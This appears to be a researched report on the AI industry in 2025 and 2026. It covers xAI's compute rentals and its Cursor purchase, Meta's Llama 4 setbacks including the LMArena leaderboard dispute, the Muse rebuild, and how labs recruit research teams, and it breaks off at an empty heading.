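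The last result is an inference. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, including $2.37 billion from its satellite internet business, so AI and rockets together must have made about $420 million. Rockets had lost $662 million in the first quarter. If they were still losing money, AI made a profit.

Most of the revenue in 2025 had little to do with AI models. Advertising on X brought in $1.84 billion, while "AI solutions and infrastructure" brought in $1.36 billion, up from $892 million in 2024. By comparison, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the start of 2026 and $30 billion by the end of March.

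### Renting Colossus to rivals

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, the newer site. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's S-1 that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. In the same passage, SpaceX presented the deal as a use for part of its capacity while it trained Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

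A less flattering explanation appeared in June. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 for its own models. SpaceX had tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away and ran into delays in passing data between them. The site also had aging network equipment and several generations of Nvidia chips.

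These problems matter a great deal in training. In a large run, thousands of chips each work on part of the calculation, then exchange results before any of them can start the next step, so one slow chip or connection holds up all the others. A data center with a mix of chips can therefore deliver much less computing power to a single run than its total suggests. Inference suffers less, since separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. This may be why the same building was worth more to Anthropic than to xAI, although Anthropic's mix of uses there isn't public. SpaceX has filled its newer sites with a single generation of chips.

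Both explanations can be true. The site suited xAI poorly, and a rival with fast-growing sales was willing to pay well for it. Either way, xAI built Colossus at the speed that made it famous by buying whatever chips were available, which left it awkward to train on two years later.

Rent soon made up most of the AI segment's revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, one customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue, The Next Web reported. That is about $1.5 billion, or nearly 60% of the segment's revenue and more than 80% of its growth since the same quarter of 2025. Anthropic was still paying a reduced fee at the time. Without that customer, the segment's revenue would have risen from $737 million to about $1 billion, which is respectable for an ordinary software business but not for one spending $15.8 billion a quarter on equipment.

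*Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic was paying SpaceX around $3.1 billion a month by November. Together with Google's rent, that is about $12 billion a quarter, well above the whole AI segment's revenue between July and September. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX also held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, and that Musk was at first reluctant to enter this business.

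SpaceX is still adding computing power. Epoch AI estimates that its Colossus 2 is now the world's largest AI data center, and in May SpaceX was planning to expand it to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents. According to S&P Global (2026), the company's target in August was up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for AI by the end of 2027, though about 15 gigawatts was more realistic. By comparison, OpenAI's data centers together drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It is unclear how much of SpaceX's new capacity will go to Grok.

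### The rebuild around Cursor

Musk relied on an outside company, Cursor, to rebuild xAI. Cursor makes a code editor with AI built in. By 2026 programming had become the most valuable use of frontier models, and xAI was weak at it. xAI's own staff often used Anthropic's Claude to write code, according to a Bloomberg report that Pearl cites.

In April 2026, SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor to develop models together on Colossus, with an option to buy Cursor. In June, SpaceX said it would go ahead with the purchase for $60 billion. If the deal had fallen through, SpaceX would have owed Cursor $1.5 billion in cash and another $8.5 billion in deferred service fees, according to The Decoder. The deal closed in mid-August.

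The price of Cursor, a code editor, was about 44 times what xAI's AI solutions and infrastructure earned in 2025, and nearly five times what the AI segment spent on equipment that year. A company that has the chips and still pays this much evidently thinks it is missing something else. Cursor had customers who used AI for hours a day, engineers who knew what those customers wanted, and records of where models succeeded and failed at real programming tasks.

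Grok 4.5, released on July 8, was the first model that xAI trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). In June, Musk had said that it combined a new base model with additional training on Cursor's data. The base model had 1.5 trillion parameters, he said, three times as many as the one then serving Grok users on X. He said that early tests put Grok 4.5 close to Anthropic's Claude Opus, or perhaps ahead (IANS, 2026, *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla*). He also promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year.

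Grok 4.6 followed on August 12, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported, and Grok 4.7 came in the autumn. With Grok 4.6, xAI had narrowed its gap on Epoch's index by about a third since April. Cursor's data may have contributed, but the base model also tripled in size over the same period, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

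On or around August 15, Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The account comes from five unnamed insiders, but it fits what Musk had written publicly in March. At the meeting, he also praised Anthropic, by then his largest known AI tenant.

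The purchase also brought turnover. About 45 people left Cursor between April and late August, though the company hired more people than it lost. In November, SpaceX laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. That was most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

### Which explanation fits the record

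A late start is the weakest of the usual explanations. xAI was founded eight years after OpenAI and two years after Anthropic, yet it nearly caught both with Grok 4. Its age doesn't explain why it then fell behind again. Starting late probably mattered more in coding tools, where the leaders had already spent time observing how programmers work.

A shortage of compute doesn't fit the timing either. Colossus had about a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2024, and xAI as a whole had nearly 40% as much a year later. The first figure leaves out chips that xAI rented elsewhere, so the gap narrowed by less than this comparison implies. But it did narrow during 2025, and xAI's models lost ground in the months that followed. Compute can affect models with a delay, and the trouble at Colossus 1 shows that counting chips overstates xAI's useful compute. Still, it is hard to argue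 that xAI fell behind because others widened their lead in chips.

Staff turnover fits the timing better. The gap widened as most of the people who had designed the earlier models left. Some of what a lab knows, including what it tried that didn't work, is known only to its researchers, and a new team can waste months relearning it. At the sixfold rate, losing three months would be equivalent to losing more than a third of the company's chips. However, people also leave labs that are already slipping, so the decline may have caused some of the departures. Turnover doesn't always make a lab fall behind, either. OpenAI remained at the frontier after losing the group that founded Anthropic, perhaps because it had more people left who knew how the work was done.

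Changing priorities probably made the turnover worse. In less than two years, xAI took over a social network, became part of a rocket company with plans for data centers in orbit, built a video generator and then dismissed most of the team behind it, reorganized itself around coding, and began renting computing power to its competitors. Some of these moves were sensible, since renting out Colossus 1 pays for a good deal of new equipment and coding was the right market to enter. But a frontier model takes many months from the first experiments to release, and a team that changes direction every few months has trouble finishing one. In May, SpaceX wrote that it was training Grok 5, but the models it released that summer and autumn were Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7.

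The lack of business customers is a good explanation for a narrower problem, Grok's weakness at long programming tasks. Grok's record of offensive output may have helped put businesses off. Its users came largely from X, where people ask for quick answers, jokes and pictures, so xAI could learn little from their requests about how an agent fails in the third hour of a programming task. Anthropic's paying customers ran into such failures constantly. xAI could have hired people to write programming problems, as other labs do, but that is a poor substitute for large numbers of professionals using the product in their work. SpaceX's willingness to pay $60 billion for Cursor is the best evidence that its managers agreed.

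SpaceX can now rent out its chips so profitably that using them for its own research also means giving up substantial revenue. In November, Musk warned SpaceX's engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired, and that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Google's contract works out at about $8,400 per chip per month. At that price, an experiment that uses 50,000 chips for a month costs SpaceX around $420 million in lost rent, whether or not it leads to a better Grok.

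## Why did Meta's Llama models fall behind, and what did the rebuild achieve?

Unlike xAI, Meta had a research lab that dated from 2013 and a profitable business to pay for it. Yet its Llama models went from nearly matching the best closed models in mid-2024 to trailing them badly in April 2025. The best-supported explanation is that rivals had learned to train models to reason at length, and Meta had not yet released one that could. Zuckerberg responded by reorganizing the company's AI work, and the Muse models that followed closed part of the gap in 2026.

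### The leading open-weight family

Meta's Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) released the first Llama in early 2023. Universities and startups adapted it to their own needs, and Llama became the usual starting point for such work. The largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. The table shows its percentage scores from Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), next to those of three closed models.

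| Test | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

Meta chose these tests, but outside results are similar. In *Llama 4 Maverick*, Epoch AI gives Meta's July 2024 model a score of 128 on its index, two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

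Llama lost its lead among open models a year later. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, then pulled further ahead. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert named Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the new default choice. By August 2026, Qwen had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, while Meta's models had been downloaded 227 million times since the start of the year, according to Fortune (2026). These figures are a poor count of users because one automated system can download the same model many times, but repeat downloads alone are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference.

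### What Meta released in April 2025

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. All three use a design new to Llama, called mixture of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks but saves a lot of computation by activating only a few of them for each token, the small piece of text that a model reads or writes at one time. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token, and Behemoth has nearly 2 trillion and uses 288 billion.

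Meta claimed in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of tests, and that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, the length of dozens of books. Meta had already delayed Llama 4 several times because the models missed its own targets, according to a report mentioned in The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025).

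Outside testers found Maverick respectable on short tasks and poor on long ones. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Artificial Analysis scored it at 49, just behind GPT-4o at 50 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 at 53. On Fiction.live's test of whether a model can follow a complicated story, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% of questions right at 120,000 tokens, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Meta had trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on its design to cope with longer ones, but Scout was failing at less than half the length it had trained on.

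Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, replied that outside services needed several days to set up the models properly, and denied that Meta had trained them on test questions. Faulty setups may have hurt the first results, but Maverick still looks weak in Epoch AI's data. It scored 132 on the index, only four points more than Meta's model from nine months earlier, and ranked 15th at its release. On a test of editing code in several programming languages, it scored 16%, while an OpenAI model released the following week scored 32%.

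Maverick's size partly explains this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Meta's training data came to about 30 trillion tokens, so Maverick needed roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of what the same rule gives for the largest Llama 3. Meta had first released the models that took less computing power to train and was holding back the largest one.

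Behemoth was much closer to frontier scale. If it trained on all the data, the calculation is

6 × 288 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

Meta ran the training on 32,000 GPUs, each performing 390 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the run would take about seven weeks and total half of 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26. Meta clearly had the resources for a run of this size a year earlier.

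Meta could not turn Behemoth into a releasable model. It first planned to launch Behemoth in April, at its conference for AI developers, then in June, then in the fall or later, according to unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal report, republished as Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). They said that engineers were struggling to improve the model and feared it wouldn't live up to Meta's public statements. Meta's spokesman declined to comment. In a memo to staff at the end of June, Zuckerberg wrote of plans for Llama 4.1 and 4.2 but did not mention Behemoth. None of the three models seems to have come out. Meta's developer site still listed Llama 4 as the newest Llama after the company had released Muse Spark 1.3.

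### The leaderboard dispute

Meta's launch post also gave Maverick a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard then known as Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

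1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

The score put Maverick in second place, but Meta had earned it with what its post called an "experimental chat version", a different model from the Maverick that people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version had given longer answers with more formatting and many emojis. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta had optimized it for the test.

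The downloadable version ranked 32nd. That drop overstates the difference in quality, because many scores were close together and the ranking had oddities. The Decoder pointed out that older Qwen models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined a wider practice on the site, in which developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The researchers combined records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 to find models under cover names. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's separate image leaderboard.

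The researchers estimated the benefit with a simulation and a live trial. In the simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for only 10 versions. In the trial, two identical copies of a model by the AI company Cohere scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so luck could explain the first difference and possibly the second. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

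In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the researchers' numbers. It argued that they had drawn their simulated scores from a bell curve and chosen its width arbitrarily. Its own analysis gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. LMArena also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024.

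Most of the disagreement depends on how much the versions differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 versions will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. A 50-point gain from 20 versions therefore implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, whereas LMArena's 11-point gain from 50 versions implies about 5. The low figure is expected because LMArena simulated identical submissions, according to its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, and the scores of identical submissions can differ only by luck.

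Meta had little reason to test 27 identical models. Versions of a model differ in tone, length and layout, and if a developer picks the one voters like best, its higher score won't fade as more votes come in. LMArena counts that as a real improvement. It may be one for casual conversation, but the score is weak evidence of better coding or reasoning.

Willison objected that LMArena had ignored the incentive to game the site in its reply. LMArena had stressed that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. That safeguard failed with Llama 4 because the high score belonged to a version that people couldn't download. LMArena has since promised to mark scores as provisional when a developer has tested more than ten versions at once.

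### Why Llama 4 disappointed

OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba followed. Meta still had none in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* suggested that Meta had missed the shift to reasoning models.

Behemoth's early results support this view. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several tests but fell behind three reasoning models: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is a little unfair, because a reasoning model uses more computation on each answer and Meta could later have trained Behemoth to reason. Still, DeepSeek-R1 beat Meta's largest model with a newer method and only 37 billion parameters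 in use at a time, about an eighth as many as Behemoth.

Meta reported that the worked examples used in post-training could make a model too rigid. The model then tried too few approaches during reinforcement learning and did worse at reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta discarded more than half of the examples for its smaller models and 95% for Behemoth. It also had to rebuild its reinforcement learning software to handle a model as large as Behemoth.

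Meta presented all this as progress, and much of it probably was. But Llama 4 was also Meta's first mixture-of-experts model and the first Llama trained on text, images and video together from the start. When a model disappoints after so many changes at once, engineers struggle to tell which change caused the problem.

The evidence about management is weaker. The claim that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for Behemoth's lack of progress comes only from the Journal's unnamed sources. The Journal reported in the same article that 11 of the 14 researchers on the first Llama paper had left Meta. Their departures are easy to verify but explain little, because a different team built the later models, including the successful Llama 3. Thompson wrote in Stratechery that Meta seemed to lack direction in AI. After interviewing Zuckerberg, he felt he had more ideas than Zuckerberg about what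 the technology could do for Meta's business.

As he was leaving Meta, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different tests. In the interview, which The Decoder summarized, he also said that Zuckerberg was upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. LeCun wasn't a neutral witness, because the reorganization had cost him influence. But his statement about the tests fits what LMArena had already published, and Zuckerberg did hand control to newcomers.

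### The reorganization

In his June 2025 memo, Zuckerberg moved all of Meta's work on large models, including FAIR, into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its head was Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had recruited from the data company Scale AI in an expensive hiring campaign. The existing teams would continue working on Llama while a small new group started on the next generation of models, aiming to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

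Wang reorganized the division again in August, according to Fortune (2025). By then he oversaw thousands of people. The unit that builds the frontier models became known as TBD Lab, according to VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*. A small separate lab could abandon Llama's methods without first persuading the people who had developed them, but the separation also left everyone else unsure of their standing. People quoted by the Journal said that even before the memo, some candidates had hesitated to join because repeated restructuring had made it unclear who was in charge.

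The older research group lost its best-known figure, Yann LeCun, that autumn. He had briefly reported to Wang, whom he called inexperienced, although he said that Wang never tried to direct his work. In November 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) relayed a report that LeCun planned to leave and found a startup. The following June, Meta appointed Dawn Song to lead AI research. She said the next frontier was "economically valuable" agents, according to *'The goal is not to replace humans'* (Hale, 2026). Her comment suggests that Meta wanted its research closer to its products.

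The new lab's first model was apparently late. In March 2026, Senior Executive's *Why Even Big Tech Is Struggling to Win the AI Race* mentioned reports that Meta had delayed a model called Avocado and had discussed licensing Google's Gemini 3. The article named no source for either report and consisted mostly of reactions from business executives, so it is weaker evidence than the Journal's account of Behemoth. Within weeks, Meta released a model of its own, which may have been Avocado under another name.

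### The Muse models

That model was Muse Spark, released in April 2026. It was Meta's first AI model in a year, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*. It accepted text, images and speech, and could reason, use tools and coordinate several agents. Muse Spark placed fourth on Artificial Analysis' index and led some tests of health knowledge and image understanding, but it was weak at coding and agent work. Meta described it as proof that the new design worked and said larger models would follow.

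Muse Spark was also closed. Anyone could use it for free in Meta's app, but only selected partners could build on it. The developers who had made Llama popular could no longer download and modify Meta's newest model.

With Muse Spark 1.1, released on July 9, Meta worked on the model's weak points. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) claimed large improvements in coding and in operating a computer. The model could now take in 1 million tokens, up from 262,000, and split a project among several copies of itself. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, all three companies had been improving their models too. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War* judged Muse Spark 1.1 strong at using tools but roughly second-tier in overall intelligence.

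Version 1.1 was the first model that Meta charged developers to use. The price started at $1.25 per million input tokens, according to Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026). The software company Box said the model was competitive with the leading ones on Box's own set of business tasks. Box's comment appeared in Meta's announcement, alongside similar ones from other early partners, so it was likely to be favorable.

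Independent developers were friendly but cautious. Willison (2026) had early access and wrote a plugin for the model. Osmani, a developer who writes about AI tools, planned to use version 1.1 for agent work and for tasks where cost matters. He also asked Meta to return to open weights and, with good reason after Llama 4, to publish its benchmark methods.

In September, Meta launched an assistant, also called Muse, that works across a person's apps, draws on personal information and continues tasks in the background. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that Android Authority's reviewers found it "surprisingly useful in practice". One outlet's review can't show how well it works for most people, but it is a better sign than a benchmark score because the reviewers used the finished product.

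Muse Wonder and a version called Muse Wonder Full followed on October 12. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claimed the best results of any model on key tests of agents, memory and coding. Meta trained both models at Prometheus, a data center with about a gigawatt of power. The company emphasized their ability to remember useful facts about a person between conversations and to keep working on a long task when the first approach fails. Developers got access first, and Meta planned to bring the models to the Muse assistant next, starting with paying subscribers.

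The most informative part of the announcement is an experiment on generalization. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on the kinds of tasks it had targeted in post-training and on other kinds that it hadn't. Both models did better on the other tasks when they had more time to reason. But when the two models scored equally on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full scored higher on the others. Meta attributes this to Wonder's larger and stronger base model, which is the model produced by pre-training.

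If Meta is right, Muse Spark 1.3's tie with OpenAI and xAI in September made the model look more capable than it is. It fell after Artificial Analysis changed its tests, as would be expected if its skills were concentrated in the kinds of tasks it had practiced. However, Meta ran the experiment itself, on tasks it chose, and compared only two models, which differ in more than size.

Independent results for Wonder are scarce. On Surge AI's tax benchmark, it scored close to GPT-6 Astra but well below the leading Claude models. This is consistent with Wonder being near the frontier, but it doesn't support Meta's broader claim to lead on professional agents.

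On November 9, Meta released Muse Ember, its smallest model, for routine work such as pulling facts out of long documents. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Meta also said no model on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard scored higher at a lower cost per task. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, but the costs are Meta's estimates. A cheap, capable small model helps a company that wants to offer an assistant to billions of people, even if it doesn't improve Meta's position at the top of the rankings.

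### What about a year of rebuilding changed

Meta's models now reason, use tools and write code well enough to compete for paying developers, which Llama 4 could not do. On Epoch's index, the gap between Meta's score and the record shrank by more than a third between Maverick and August 2026. All of that narrowing came with the first Muse Spark. Later Spark updates raised Meta's score, but the leaders improved at least as fast, though Wonder may have narrowed the gap again.

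On one index, Meta therefore roughly met Zuckerberg's target of reaching the frontier in about a year, when Muse Spark 1.3 tied with OpenAI's model in September, but it missed the target on the other. Meta has also not regained Llama's position among open models, and by keeping its strongest models closed it has removed the main reason many developers had for choosing it.

The order of events also suggests that extra computing power became useful to Meta only once it had a training method that worked. In early 2025, Meta could pay for a frontier-sized training run but had nothing to release at the end of it. A year and a half later, after replacing its training methods and much of its leadership, it trained a larger base model and got a product it could sell. Meta changed its methods, people and computing power at about the same time, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

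## Can a company buy a leading research team?

A company can hire leading researchers and gain much of their old lab's knowledge, but it can't be sure of keeping them. In 2025 Meta hired people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on some of the largest pay packages ever reported for employees. The Muse models they built brought Meta back to within about half a year of the leaders. By September 2026, three of its most prominent recruits, Ruoming Pang, Jiahui Yu and Andrew Tulloch, had left. Google had meanwhile lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI, less than two years after it brought him back through a $2.7 billion deal.

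### How companies acquire researchers

The simplest way to recruit a team is to offer each researcher a salary, bonus and stock. The stock usually vests in installments over about four years, and an employee who leaves early forfeits the rest. But a rival can offer to make up for the forfeited shares, so in practice vesting raises the cost of hiring a researcher away more than it prevents the move.

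Paying more in the first year makes an offer more tempting, but it also reduces how much a researcher loses by leaving early. *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, cites a July 2025 WIRED report that Meta was offering some researchers up to $300 million over four years, including about $100 million in the first year. If such a package vested evenly, someone who left after 14 months would keep 14/48 of it, or $87.5 million. With $100 million in the first year and the rest spread evenly over the other three, they would keep about $111 million.

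Researchers want compute as well as pay, because they need it to test their ideas. 智东西 reported that Zuckerberg promised candidates unlimited computing resources. The compute could be worth more than the salary. At the price Google pays SpaceX, 2,000 chips for one person's experiments would cost around $200 million a year, while the package that WIRED described averages $75 million a year. But a promise of compute is hard to enforce, and a company may want the chips back when demand for one of its products grows quickly.

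California, where most of these labs are based, makes hiring from rivals unusually easy. State law voids almost all non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave, so a researcher can move from OpenAI to Meta almost immediately. Trade secret law still forbids taking code or documents, but researchers remember which experiments failed. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some departing staff to non-competes of up to a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, much of what they know is out of date by the time they can use it elsewhere.

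A company can also buy a whole startup and get the code, the customers and all the staff, including people who would have turned down an individual offer. California allows non-competes when owners sell their business, so the buyer can stop the founders from immediately starting a rival. The main drawbacks are delay and uncertainty. In the United States, the buyer in a large deal must notify the antitrust authorities and wait, usually for 30 days, and a full investigation can take a year or more. Foreign governments can also intervene. The Information's *Why Google Star AI Researcher Joined OpenAI* (2026) mentions that China forced Meta to unwind a $2 billion deal, apparently its purchase of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents.

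The owners may also refuse to sell. In 2025 Meta tried to buy Perplexity, an AI search company, and Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Fortune reported that both turned Meta down. Meta then hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company pays a startup for a license to its technology and hires its founders and selected researchers. The startup continues with its remaining staff. The fee gives the startup's investors their return, and the large company gets its team within days, without taking on the startup's customers, debts or lawsuits. Because it doesn't buy the startup, it may avoid automatic antitrust review.

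The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Microsoft's 2024 deal with the startup Inflection. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger but cleared it. By then Inflection's former staff had been working at Microsoft for months, and a regulator can't easily make people return to an employer they chose to leave.

### What four deals delivered

The table lists the amounts reported at the time. Three of the deals followed the license-and-hire pattern. Meta instead bought a large minority stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data.

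| Deal | Terms | Who moved | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million, mostly for a license | Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff | Microsoft began its own MAI models; Inflection turned from its chatbot to business customers |
| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion, including a license | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and several researchers | Shazeer co-led Gemini, then left for OpenAI in June 2026 |
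| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion, including a license | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and some researchers | Google released a coding tool, Antigravity, in November 2025; the startup Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and a few colleagues | Wang ran the rebuild that led to Muse; Scale lost business and cut staff |

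Google's Windsurf deal is the clearest case of a quick return. Google needed a coding product, Windsurf made a code editor with AI built in, and four months after the deal Google had a coding product. The Inflection deal brought Microsoft a respected team and a new head for its consumer AI, but two and a half years later none of Microsoft's own models was among the leaders.

eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* gives the terms of the Scale deal. Meta got almost half of the business as well as Wang, so the whole $14.3 billion shouldn't be treated as the price of hiring him. But the deal damaged that business. Google and OpenAI had been Scale customers, and both pulled back once a competitor owned almost half of it. Within weeks, Scale laid off 14% of its staff.

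### Shazeer's return and second exit

Shazeer was one of the eight researchers who developed the Transformer. He left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had built with De Freitas. The two then founded Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters. The 2024 deal brought him back along with several other researchers, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026). He became a vice president of engineering and one of the leaders of Gemini.

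In June 2026, Noam Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026). He called the decision difficult and praised the Google team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Shazeer was "one of the people" he had "most wanted to work with", according to ITWeb. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so joining then may have been financially attractive.

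The deal gave Google about 22 months of Shazeer's work, along with the other researchers and the license. During that time Google went from trailing its rivals to briefly holding the record on Epoch's index. Nobody outside Google can say how much of this was due to him. But if he helped Google release a leading model a few months sooner, the deal could have been worth the price, given that Google now spends more than $50 billion a quarter on equipment.

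His exit also shows a weakness of very large payments. Shazeer had reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the 2024 deal. Someone that rich can afford to give up unvested stock, and will probably care more about their colleagues and projects.

### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta's campaign began in April 2025, shortly after the disappointing launch of Llama 4, when Zuckerberg asked Wang for advice in a phone call. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo. Its first principle, according to Witman (2026) in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, was that Meta needed only a small number of very good people. The second was that Meta should be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg wanted someone who could persuade top researchers to leave their labs, and in June he hired Wang to do it.

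Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined Meta to lead its work on products. Meta reportedly put billions into his investment firm to recruit him. Zuckerberg approached many of the researchers himself.

The size of the offers is still disputed. Altman said publicly that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and even more in annual pay. As a competitor, he had an interest in making anyone who accepted look greedy. Meta denied that anyone was getting $100 million just for signing. It said that only a few leadership roles came with packages of that size, and that the figure combined several kinds of pay. Meta's account is compatible with WIRED's report, because first-year pay of $100 million can consist mostly of stock.

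The largest figure is for Tulloch, who worked at Meta for 11 years, moved to OpenAI in 2023, and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Meta offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion, assuming the highest bonuses and excellent stock performance. Meta disputed that description at the time. Tulloch declined the offer, then joined a few months later on undisclosed terms. The $1.5 billion is therefore the most the declined offer might have paid, and nobody has shown that he earned close to that amount.

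On one Friday in June 2025, Meta signed Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren from OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). By late July, more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta within two months, and Meta had named Zhao chief scientist of the new lab (Fortune, 2025). Pang, who had led the team behind Apple's AI models, also joined that summer.

Zuckerberg's memo at the end of June listed 11 new researchers. Seven came from OpenAI, and he credited six of them with work on its reasoning models. Meta's own teams had not yet built one. Zhao had been a key researcher on the first reasoning model, o1, and Trapit Bansal had pioneered the use of reinforcement learning to train a model's written reasoning. Jack Rae had led the work on reasoning for Google's Gemini 2.5.

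Ten months after the hiring campaign began in earnest, Meta released Muse Spark. It scored 52 on the version of Artificial Analysis' index then in use, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta changed much else at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new hires, but it would probably have taken longer without them.

### Who stayed and who left

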